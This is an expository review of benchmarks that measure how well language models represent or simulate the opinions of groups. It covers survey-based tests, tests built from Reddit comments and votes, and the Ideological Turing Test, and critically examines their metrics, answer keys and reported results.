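*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and measured the similarity between its answers and each country's as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts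 of Europe and South America. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make it answer like speakers of those languages.

Naming a country worked better on average, but on one question it made the model overcorrect. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31 per cent of Russians said it was unacceptable and 42.1 per cent said it was acceptable. Without the country's name, the model put only 0.8 per cent on "morally unacceptable". When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it put 73.9 per cent on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 per cent on "morally acceptable", and its explanation was that Russians hold traditional family values.

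### Describing a group and simulating it

The early tests may have made models look worse than they were. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) first told a model how often a biased coin came up heads and had it simulate a flip. The model's next-word probabilities should have matched the frequency in the prompt but were badly off. It did much better when it wrote out a run of 30 flips or just stated the odds.

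The researchers then tried the same three methods on opinions, using 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and a new set about which books people would like to read. They measured error by total variation, where lower is better. Giving every answer an equal share scored 0.363. GPT-4 scored 0.550 from its next-word probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote 30 simulated answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. It therefore did much worse or clearly better than equal shares, depending on how its answers were collected. OpinionQA had used next-word probabilities, so some of its negative findings about steering may be due to that method.

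Meister and colleagues call the difference between stating percentages and producing simulated answers the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and define it as

gap = (error when simulating ÷ error when describing) − 1

The figure was about 44 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and about 21 per cent for GPT-4. Part of it is due to chance, since 30 random draws from the true distribution would still have an error of 0.115. The rest is a real weakness, and it can look like stereotyping. Models simulating Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25 per cent of the time, when the real figure was 12 per cent. Showing the models a group's real answers to five similar questions reduced this a lot.

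The researchers also had people guess how each group would answer. On the American questions, GPT-4 scored 0.204 and people scored 0.250, where lower is better. But people are bad at guessing what the other party thinks, so doing better than them does not show that GPT-4 is accurate enough to replace a survey.

Later tests have found the same gap. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two approaches on 84 policy questions and 20 groups. In 77 per cent of cases, asking GPT-4o-mini for percentages came closer to the real spread of answers than polling 20 simulated individuals, who agreed with each other far too much.

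Post-training seems to be partly responsible. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models before and after post-training on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The post-trained versions were generally better at stating percentages, but the raw versions were always better at simulating respondents. In the simulations, the raw versions shrank the differences between groups to about 70 per cent of their real size, and the post-trained versions roughly doubled them.

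One explanation is that post-training leaves a model with a single character, the helpful assistant, so a model asked to answer as a Republican produces the assistant's imitation of one. Many such imitations would sound alike. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes a model's output less varied. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the strongest models show the same trade-off, because developers don't release the versions from before post-training.

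### How current models do

Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model that Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for percentages. Dividing its error by three to match OpinionQA's scale gives a score of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for an uninformed guess that gives every answer an equal share. The model closed a little over half the gap between that guess and a perfect match.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) builds that comparison into its score, where 0 means no better than equal shares and 100 means a perfect match. Of 45 models tested across 20 datasets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Those models are old now, but two patterns matter for contested views. The models had the most trouble with religious and ideological groups. Post-training improved their answers on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions that divide people.

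In the newest test, *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask how many randomly chosen people it would take to match a model's accuracy. They calculate this number by dividing the variance of a single person's answer by the model's average squared error. They tested sixteen models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 people and GPT-6 Astra 21, while a baseline that gave each answer option an equal share was worth 4.

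A random sample of 23 people will typically miss by about ten percentage points on a question that splits 60 to 40. The average of 23 somewhat understates the best model's accuracy on most questions. The model beat a sample that size on three questions out of four, and the tenth of questions it predicted worst produced half its squared error. It did better on 250 questions from polls taken after its training, where it matched a sample of 49. Most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models are more accurate. On the African, Latin American and GlobalOpinionQA questions, even the best model matched a sample of only 13 to 17.

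For groups within a country, the strongest model's estimates were as accurate as a survey of 27 group members. When Bang and colleagues also gave the model the results for the whole country, that number rose to 163. The national result alone was only as accurate as a survey of 15 members, so the model must have had a good deal of information about how the groups differ from everyone else.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, are more pessimistic about how models represent groups. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models the profiles of real survey respondents and checked how much a person's group explained their answers. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 per cent in reality and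 up to 67 per cent in the models. Yet when the researchers asked the models for percentages and pooled all the groups, the totals were close to the real ones, which can happen when exaggerations in opposite directions cancel out.

These results may be compatible, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested older models, asked about one person at a time, and gave the models no real result to start from. But the larger models they tested exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, so scale alone may not have fixed the exaggeration.

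### What the design shows and misses

A survey's great advantage is that it records dissent. If 31 per cent of Russians disapprove of sex before marriage, a model loses marks for putting the figure at 74 per cent or at zero. The answer key also comes from a sample selected to represent the group, rather than from whoever chose to post. For a small group, that sample can still be poor. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 15 respondents give a much less stable picture than 350.

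Many groups don't appear in survey results. A faith that makes up one per cent of a country will have about 30 members in a survey of 3,000 people, often too few to report separately. Pollsters also sort people by traits such as age, income, party and religion, so the results have no row for a group like r/childfree, whose members share a wish not to have children.

A survey test also doesn't measure whether a model understands people's reasons. Two people can both choose "strongly oppose" on abortion, one because she thinks a fetus has a soul and the other because he thinks the law should protect anything with a heartbeat. A model could get the percentage exactly right, attribute the opposition to hatred of women, and still receive the same score. The score also doesn't depend on the model's choice of words, since the pollster wrote both the question and the answers. Santurkar and colleagues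 say it is an open question whether multiple-choice results carry over to the free text that people get from chatbots.

The results also depend on the prompt's wording. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict what 340 Americans thought about vaccines. Of the respondents, 70 per cent agreed that vaccines are safe and 4 per cent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would disagree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 per cent would, and Claude's errors were far larger for Republicans than for Democrats. Huang and Lee then rewrote the prompt as a formal survey record. On a question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, this made Claude's predictions agree better with individuals' answers but made their overall distribution less accurate, which didn't happen with the other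 two models. A prompt carefully tested on one model may therefore make another model's predictions worse.

A model can match the real percentages on every question and still describe people who don't exist. For example, a simulated sample could have the right number of people who pray every day and the right number who are sure there is no God, but they could be the same people. To test for this, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one across 100 questions. They reported a ratio, where 1 means that the simulation is as good as a second human sample. On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer at random from the real percentages scored better, at 1.16, even though this method makes no attempt to produce a coherent person.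 The comparison isn't fair, because the baseline had access to the real answers and the models didn't. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, found something similar with GPT-5.4 in Singapore. The model got average opinions moderately right, but it understated how much people differ and misrepresented which opinions go together.

Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, but no more than 79 on any other programme. Bang and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the survey's published results. Remembered results are still useful to someone who wants to know what Americans think about those questions, but the model's performance on them is weak evidence of how it will do on a question that no pollster has asked.

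### Why a match isn't approval

A model that matches the group in the worked example has given four incompatible answers in the right proportions, so it can't agree with all of them. Similarly, Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model could be highly steerable towards several groups that disagree with one another. If its answers on abortion match Democrats' views when it is asked about Democrats, and Republicans' views when it is asked about Republicans, it has shown that it can represent both parties' views.

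Representativeness measures the answers a model gives when it hasn't been asked to speak for any group. If these default answers resemble those of wealthy liberals, that is some evidence that the model endorses their views. But a close match to a whole population shows only that the model's answers vary as people's do. Reports sometimes conflate this score with the one for answers given when the model is asked to speak for a group, so a reader who sees that a model "aligns with conservatives" needs to know whether it was prompted to do so.

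A model that answers as a frightened member of the group is easier to mistake for an advocate than one that reports what percentage of the group holds each view. Today's chatbots are also generally more accurate when they report percentages, so that method suits anyone who only needs to know how opinion divides, although it doesn't explain why people are worried.

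## Tests built from what communities write

Surveys don't report the views of r/childfree as a separate group, but its members have written many comments about their lives. Researchers can build a test from such comments, which contain people's reasons and vocabulary as well as their positions. The answer key is the hard part, because somebody has to read the comments and decide what the community thinks, whereas a survey comes with percentages.

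*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) was the first test of this kind, and it used a national survey of voters as its answer key. The researchers trained two copies of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on about 4.7 million tweets each, one on tweets from committed Republicans and the other on tweets from committed Democrats. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic copy's most likely next word was "hero" and the Republican copy's was "liar". The researchers had each copy write a thousand such sentences about each of 30 public figures and groups, scored how positive the sentences were, and used the scores to guess which party liked each one more. Their best version agreed with the survey 97 per cent of the time. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70 per cent, and searching the tweets for people's surnames and scoring the tone scored 93 per cent, so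 the trained models got only about one more answer right out of 30 than the surname search.

In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) used forum comments instead of a survey. They gave comments from five political forums and three diet forums to GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, and had it write multiple-choice questions along with each forum's answers. They called these answers "semi-ground truths" and had human annotators check some of them. The method is very cheap (the political questions cost about two dollars), and two of the researchers later used it for STEER-BENCH.

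### One question, from comments to score

STEER-BENCH covers 19 domains, from religion and politics to football and video games. One of its 30 pairs of forums is r/Feminism and r/MensRights. In 2024, members of both argued about whether a woman alone in a forest would be safer meeting a bear or a man she didn't know, a popular question online at the time.

Chen and colleagues collected the year's posts and comments from both forums and ran a program that groups texts by similarity. One resulting topic had the keywords "bear", "forest", "woman" and "safer", and both forums had discussed it enough for the researchers to keep it. They drew 50 comments on the topic from each forum and gave them to GPT-4o without the forums' names. They also told it not to use background knowledge, so that it would rely on the comments rather than on what it had already learned about feminists. GPT-4o could probably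 have identified the forums anyway, but the instruction may still have helped.

GPT-4o then wrote three open questions, with a short answer from each forum, and two multiple-choice questions with four options each. The researchers had asked for questions the two forums would answer differently. One open question was why some people would choose the bear. One forum's answer was that these people feel safer from malicious intent, and the other's was that the choice is irrational because bears are physically more dangerous. One multiple-choice question was "What comparison is often made between bears and men in this discussion?", and its options included "Danger level" and "Sexual violence". For each forum, GPT-4o marked one option as correct. These marks are silver labels, meaning that a model produced them and people checked only a sample.

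The researchers ask a model the multiple-choice question on behalf of r/Feminism, and it replies with a single letter. It gets a point if the letter matches GPT-4o's label for r/Feminism. The researchers repeat this for r/MensRights. The model's accuracy is the share of possible points it earns.

The bear question isn't very good. It tests which comparison people make rather than what they believe, and a member of either forum could reasonably choose either option. Someone who understood r/Feminism perfectly might still lose the point if the 50 comments given to GPT-4o happened to stress the other comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have more than one plausible answer.

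The researchers repeated the process four times per topic with fresh comments, which produced eight multiple-choice questions for each of 347 topics. The published total of 5,552 counts every question twice, once for each forum, so there are fewer than 2,800 different questions. Some questions aren't about the dispute the pair of forums is meant to represent. For example, r/Parenting and r/childfree share topics such as pets and birthday parties, and many pairs have a topic that seems to be people arguing about each other's comments.

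### What 65 per cent means

Chen and colleagues tried five kinds of prompt on 13 models. These are the results for three of the better ones:

| What the prompt contained | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.549 | 0.545 | 0.543 |
| Twelve examples on other topics | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.536 |
| The forum's name | 0.607 | 0.609 | 0.620 |
| Twelve examples on the same topic | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.602 |
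| Same-topic examples and the name | 0.646 | 0.631 | 0.598 |

The best accuracy was about 65 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four options. The first row is a better baseline, because the model scored about 55 per cent there without being told which community it was supposed to represent.

This is odd, since the questions are meant to divide the forums. A model that hasn't been told the forum can't adjust its answer to suit it. If the two forums' labels always differed, its answer could match at most one of them, and it would average no more than 50 per cent. A score of 55 per cent therefore suggests that the forums have the same label on roughly a tenth of the questions or more. Steering raised the best model's accuracy by about ten points, from 55 to 65, a modest effect much like the one Santurkar and colleagues found with survey questions.

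Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family. Giving models 24 or 36 examples instead of 12 made almost no difference. Further training on a forum's answers usually worked worse than putting examples in the prompt. For instance, Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, scored 0.607 with examples and 0.565 after training. Chen and colleagues suspect that a few hundred examples per forum were too few to train on.

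They name religion, diet and abortion among the easier domains, and music and technology among the harder ones. Their explanation is that keto dieters and vegans have clear norms and strong rhetoric, while people who like classical or electronic music just have different tastes. This is plausible, and music did have the lowest scores, but technology fits the explanation less well. Averaged over the 13 models, accuracy on technology was 0.55, slightly higher than on politics (0.53) and gender (0.52), which are hardly matters of taste.

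The abortion results are the most striking and the least reliable. Scores ran from 0.281 for the smallest Llama model to 0.812 for Qwen2.5-32B, and Chen and colleagues conclude that controversial domains require an understanding that only some models have. But the abortion domain has only 32 items, so those scores represent 9 and 26 correct answers. Guessing would get about 9 right, and the small Llama model did poorly on the whole test, scoring between 0.28 and 0.48 in every domain. Among the stronger models, a difference of two or three answers, or six to nine percentage points, could easily be luck.

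These 32 items may not be about the abortion debate, either. The pair is r/abortion and r/prolife, and the keywords for its two shared topics include "weeks", "feel", "support" and "baby". These words suggest people discussing particular pregnancies more than arguing over the law. The legal argument appears elsewhere in the benchmark, under politics, religion and news, where its results are combined with those for other subjects.

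All 13 models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The problems with the answer key would remain, and one of them could get worse. Chen and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's labels may favour models that resemble GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, did beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that may be a coincidence. As models improve, they will sometimes be marked wrong for reading a forum better than GPT-4o did.

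### Did people do better?

According to the abstract, human experts reach 81 per cent accuracy, about 16 points above the best models. Chen and colleagues kept this figure in the version they published in November 2025, but the body of the paper describes something different.

For each topic in a random sample, four volunteers familiar with Reddit matched two pairs of open answers to forums and answered one multiple-choice question. The researchers dropped topics that a volunteer didn't know, combined the four people's answers into a vote that gave less weight to those who were unsure, and compared the result with GPT-4o's labels. Cohen's kappa for the agreement was 0.815.

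Kappa is not accuracy. It measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers that agree and p_e is the share that would agree by chance. The volunteers chose between two options, so p_e was about 0.5. A kappa of 0.815 therefore means they agreed with the labels about 91 per cent of the time. The "81 per cent" in the abstract is probably the kappa with a percentage sign added, since the body gives no other figure close to it.

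The volunteers also had an easier task. In the bear example, they saw only "Danger level" and "Sexual violence", while the models chose among four options. The human result was a vote by four people on topics they said they knew, whereas each model answered alone on every topic. Converting the best model's 65 per cent to the same scale, with chance at 25 per cent, gives about 0.53. People may well be better than the models at this task, but measuring the gap would require giving both the same test.

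Another problem with using these volunteers to validate the key is that they knew the forums' names, so they could have matched answers to forums using stereotypes. Most people could guess which forum is more likely to call choosing the bear irrational, even if they had never read r/MensRights. If GPT-4o had written a crude but recognisable version of each side, the volunteers would have agreed with it just as often. A better check would be to ask members of r/MensRights whether they accept the answer as theirs.

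### Votes as the answer key

Reddit's users vote comments up or down, which offers a way to build a key without asking a model what the comments mean. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, used these votes to write 12,149 items about 6,919 communities. Each item has a post and about four real comments on it, chosen to differ in mood and popularity. There are four tasks:

- Choose the comment that the community liked most.
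- Predict how its approval was divided among the comments.
- Write a new comment in the community's manner.
- Work out which community a set of comments and votes came from.

For the first three tasks, the model also gets a short profile of the community. GPT-4o wrote these profiles from popular posts and comments, so a model's interpretation still affects the test, but through the questions rather than the answer key.

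DeepSeek-V3 had the best accuracy on the first task, at 40 per cent, where guessing would give about 25. GPT-4o scored 39 per cent and Grok-4 scored 37. Even Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 35, so good models did little better than mediocre ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had scored close to chance on STEER-BENCH. Chen and colleagues thought it might not know the norms of English-speaking communities because its training text was mostly in other languages. Its success on this test, also built from Reddit, makes that unlikely, and a fault in how they collected its answers seems at least as plausible.

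On the second task, Grok-4 ranked the comments best, with a rank correlation of 0.17, where 0 means no relation to the real order and 1 means a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, came closest to the real division of votes on a distance measure like those used with surveys. But its rank correlation was 0.01, and it picked the favourite comment less than 10 per cent of the time. A model that gave every comment a similar share of the votes would be likely to get such results, because these distance measures can reward near-even splits.

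DeepSeek-R1 also won the writing task by a wide margin. Three other models judged the comments, and their majority verdict agreed closely with human judges. But the researchers told the models to judge tone, style and habits of communication, so a comment could win by sounding like the community while expressing a view the community rejects.

The models looked much better at identifying communities. GPT-4o chose the right one 84 per cent of the time. Lin and Wei checked for leakage, which happens when a model can reach the right answer without the skill the test is meant to measure, for instance because it saw the same discussion in training. They reran the task without the information about how the community had voted. GPT-4o kept 92 per cent of its accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 kept 94 per cent, and most of the others kept at least 85 per cent.

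So most models needed little information about the community's preferences to do the task. They may have memorized the threads, or matched comments about knitting to the knitting forum. The check can't distinguish these explanations, but either way the task barely tests whether a model understands a community's values. A model could match topics in the same way on any test that shows it what a group talks about.

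Accuracy was also lower for small communities than for popular ones. Lin and Wei attribute this to the amount of data available about each community, plausibly, since a model will have been trained on far more text from a forum with millions of subscribers. Part of the gap may also come from the answer key. If only a dozen people voted on the comments, the community's "preference" is partly chance, and even a perfect model of the community would often be marked wrong.

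In the large forums, too, the votes are less precise than they look. Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and votes against, so a comment with 10 for and 5 against has the same score as one with 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei estimate the missing numbers from the proportion of favourable votes on the original post. This is a reasonable workaround, but people may like a post and still be bitterly divided over a comment beneath it.

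A more basic objection is that an upvote doesn't mean "I believe this". People upvote jokes, good stories and useful links, and the same person can upvote two comments that contradict each other. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what voters reward. It tested whether models could separate the highest-scoring comments from ordinary ones, using 75,000 comments from 15 forums. The measure was the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing. GPT-4o reached 0.62 when it could also see the forum's description and the comment being answered, and the newer GPT-5-mini never got above 0.57. A far smaller model trained on each forum's own votes reached 0.74.

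With simple prompts, the large models rejected more than 80 per cent of the comments that the communities had prized. Goyal and colleagues read through GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often marked down short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort. Inside jokes did well in a forum about an old online game. In r/AskHistorians, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake and approved of comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. GPT-4o misunderstood these communities' taste in comments, but a model could learn that taste without learning what anybody believes. Goyal and colleagues add that scores also depend on when someone posts, how visible the comment is, and whether others have already voted for it.

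### Reactions to the news

Another approach is to see how a community responded to an event and ask whether a model would have responded similarly. *HANDLE WITH CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) does this with news about Covid. Its benchmark, CARE, has 9,947 comments that members of 207 Reddit forums wrote in 2020 about 2,166 news articles. For each post, the researchers kept up to five of the most upvoted direct replies. They then had two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each write a comment on the same article in response to three different prompts. The first prompt didn't identify the forum, the second named it, and the third added the forum's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step.

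GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, real and simulated, as sarcastic, outraged, hopeful or another category. Human checkers accepted 96.6 per cent of its labels in a trial. Labelling the tone of a single comment is a narrower task than GPT-4o's in STEER-BENCH, which was to determine what a community thinks.

Averaged over the year, the simulations improved when the models were told the forum's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, became much better at ranking the forums by how positive or negative they were overall. But the name barely helped the models predict the reaction to a particular article. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the general attitude right for 63 per cent of posts without the name and 62 per cent with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 59 to 63 per cent. The most upvoted real comment matched the community's attitude only 68 per cent of the time, so these scores are better than they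 sound.

Sarcasm shows the difference between matching a forum's reactions overall and matching them post by post. About 22 per cent of the real reactions were sarcastic, compared with 37 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's when the prompt didn't identify the forum. With the fullest prompt, the model's share fell to 22 per cent, but it matched the tone of reactions to individual posts less well.

Wen and colleagues also compared results forum by forum. Adding the forum's name made Gemini 2.5 Pro's tone more accurate for 79 forums and less accurate for 85. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95 improved and 75 got worse. When the researchers compared the fullest prompt with one that gave no information, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on 71 forums and got worse on 103, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on 88 and got worse on 88. They conclude that the benefits of telling a model about a community are uneven, and they leave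 open which kinds of community get worse results.

There may be no particular kinds of community that do worse with the extra information. The benchmark has only about ten posts per forum, and each model wrote one comment per post, so a single lucky or unlucky comment moves a forum's score by about ten points. Even if the extra information made no difference, many forums' scores would rise and about as many would fall, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older model's split of 71 against 103 is uneven enough to suggest that the longer prompt did some harm. Finding out whether it harms particular communities would require running the simulations many times and checking whether the same forums get worse each time.

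CARE identifies a risk in steering a model with a forum's name. In one of its examples, a model given the name followed the cues in it, while the forum's members took a more negative and realistic view of the event. A forum's name describes its purpose, but members may react to news in ways the name doesn't suggest.

### Whose views a forum records

All these tests treat the people who write or vote as the community, though these people may hold stronger views than members who only read. CARE keeps only the most upvoted replies, so its answer key may never include a minority view that members regularly vote down. Chen and colleagues note that Reddit's users also tend to speak English, be comfortable with technology, and come from certain regions and age groups.

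In *CommunityLM*, both the Republican and the Democratic models rated Andrew Yang quite highly. Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination in 2020, had a large following online, and Jiang and colleagues think the result reflects who uses Twitter. They could notice this sort of error because they had a survey to compare with. STEER-BENCH has nothing outside Reddit that could reveal a similar error about r/childfree.

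Jiang and colleagues also ask whether predicting a community's opinions, instead of asking its members, risks erasing individual voices. They answer that a model is only a starting point for understanding a community and can't replace talking to its members. They're right, but this is easy to forget when working with a benchmark, because a developer can raise the score without talking to anyone in the community.

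A forum may not be the right unit for defining a community. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) sorted 301,429 users of 112 forums about city life and well-being into communities in five ways, including by main forum, by what they wrote about, and by who replied to whom. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means unrelated ones, the grouping by forum scored only 0.32 against the grouping by what people wrote about and 0.33 against the grouping by replies. Someone placed in r/Parenting by forum might be placed with night-shift nurses by another method.

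The researchers then trained a small model on each set of communities. Of the five, the model trained on communities sorted by forum wrote comments that were the easiest to trace to the right community but the least like real comments overall. A model's comments can therefore become easier to recognise as coming from a forum without becoming more like what its members write, so a test that rewards recognisable answers may favour the wrong model.

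Using only two forums for each dispute also leaves views out. He and colleagues used five political forums and included questions about legal marijuana. On taxing it, GPT-4o gave nearly the same answer for r/Conservative and r/Anarcho_Capitalism, that high taxes would help the black market, while its answer for r/Liberal was that the money should go to public services. On the main concern about young people using it, the answer for both r/Anarcho_Capitalism and r/Liberal was mental health. For r/Conservative it was the risk of moving on to harder drugs, and for r/AskThe_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, it was addiction. A benchmark that paired r/Liberal with r/Conservative would find disagreement on both questions, but one that paired r/Liberal with r/Anarcho_Capitalism would find it only on tax. Neither pair would include the view that addiction is the main concern.

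## Tests judged by people who hold the view

The simplest way to check a statement of a group's view is to ask the group's members whether it is right, which nobody did with GPT-4o's account of what r/MensRights members thought about the bear. The idea of asking members is behind the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in a post for Econlib (2011).

Caplan was replying to Paul Krugman, another economist, who had told an interviewer that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives couldn't explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this and proposed a way to check. In the original Turing Test, a judge talks to a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. In Caplan's version, he would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all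 six for an hour and vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

Caplan's post quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man who knows only his own side of a case "knows little of that". Mill reasoned that, in morals and politics, most of the argument for an opinion consists of answers to the arguments for other opinions, so someone who doesn't know those arguments has no ground for preferring his own side. He thought people needed to hear them "from persons who actually believe them", not just from their own teachers, who present them in their own way and attach refutations. Caplan turned this demand about listening into a test of speaking, since someone who has listened well should be able to pass for a believer.

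A chatbot that summarises the case against vaccines is in much the same position as Mill's teachers. Where a truth has no living opponents, Mill said people should imagine some and supply them with the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. But vaccines have plenty of living opponents, who can say whether a model has stated their case properly.

The test suits a benchmark meant to be neutral, because it works for any view, however bad. Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols give an extreme example in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, joined the Ku Klux Klan by posing as a white supremacist on the telephone, while a white colleague played the part in person. By the end, the local chapter wanted to put him in charge. Klansmen were good judges of whether Stallworth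 sounded like a Klansman, and accepting their verdict on that doesn't require accepting their other beliefs. Anthropic has adopted the test as a standard for how Claude should describe political opinions.

The judges must not know who wrote what. Soon after Caplan's post, Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried to argue like a liberal on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He explained in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that his readers were on their guard because they already knew he was a libertarian.

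### How well people imitate their opponents

Caplan's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, on Bet On It, describes a similar experiment that psychologists ran during the Vietnam War. Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) had students who supported the war ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Other students then judged the statements for their own side. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by fellow doves. Because judges often reject genuine statements too, an imitation's score is hard to interpret without the score for genuine statements.

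Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) used this comparison to set the pass mark in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 600 people in the UK for three reasons in favour of their own position on veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines, and three that someone on the other side might give. There were 100 writers on each side of each topic. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") without knowing which side the writers were on. Ten judges from each side rated each reason.

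For each position, the researchers averaged the ratings that its supporters gave to genuine arguments for it, and rounded to the nearest whole number. An imitated argument passed if supporters rated it at least that high.

| Writers | Whom they imitated | Average for genuine arguments | Average for imitations | Pass mark | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 6 | 71% |
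| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4 | 71% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 5 | 66% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 5 | 64% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 6 | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 6 | 54% |

The pass rates are hard to compare because the pass marks differ so much. A non-vegan imitating a vegan had to get an "agree", while a vegan imitating a non-vegan needed only a "neither agree nor disagree". If everyone had needed an "agree", the vegans' pass rate would have been 32 per cent, not 71. The last figure in the table may be slightly too high, because a pass mark of 6 means "agree", and Brand and colleagues report elsewhere that only 49 per cent of those imitations reached "agree".

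The averages are easier to interpret. Genuine arguments scored higher than imitations in every row, but by no more than 0.26 of a point on veganism and Brexit. On vaccines the gap was 0.57 for one side's imitations and 0.75 for the other's. So most people can give reasons for the opposing view that its holders accept nearly as readily as genuine ones, and vaccines are the hardest of the three topics. Brand and colleagues leave it open whether 54 per cent is a surprising success or a surprising failure. Many genuine arguments must also fall below their own average, so the figure doesn't mean that imitators failed about half the time at something believers always manage.

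People who passed thought slightly better of their opponents than people who failed did. The researchers had asked the Brexit and veganism writers whether the other side was ignorant, immoral and so on. On Brexit, 41 per cent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 per cent of those who failed. On veganism, with the pass marks in the table, 58 per cent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 56 per cent of those who failed. If passing instead means getting an "agree", the figures are 70 and 44 per cent. That larger gap is probably an artefact, because non-vegans passed this stricter test far more often than vegans did, and they may just think better of vegans than vegans think of them.

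Understanding opponents might make people less hostile, or the causation might run the other way. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) provides some evidence that understanding reduces hostility. In the study, 203 people argued for their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. Arguing the opposite side reduced people's animosity over the issue but also shifted their own position on it, which suggests that, at least in humans, representing a view can be a step towards endorsing it.

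Brand and colleagues found no sign that people did better if they often read about a topic or often argued about it with opponents, though the researchers had expected both to help. They also found no general advantage for minorities such as vegans, who might be expected to know the majority's arguments well.

### Real and fake partisans

The Experimental History study was closer to Caplan's design because readers had to say who was faking. In 2019, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to lie. They offered a bonus to writers who convinced most of their readers. Then 746 other partisans read 16 statements each and earned money for correctly guessing which were real.

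The researchers measured the readers' skill with a statistic called d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of real statements that readers call real, F is the share of fake statements that they call real, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If readers call 60 per cent of both the real and the fake statements real, d′ is zero, which means they did no better than chance. For both parties, d′ was roughly zero. Readers who felt confident were no more accurate than readers who didn't, and committed partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did.

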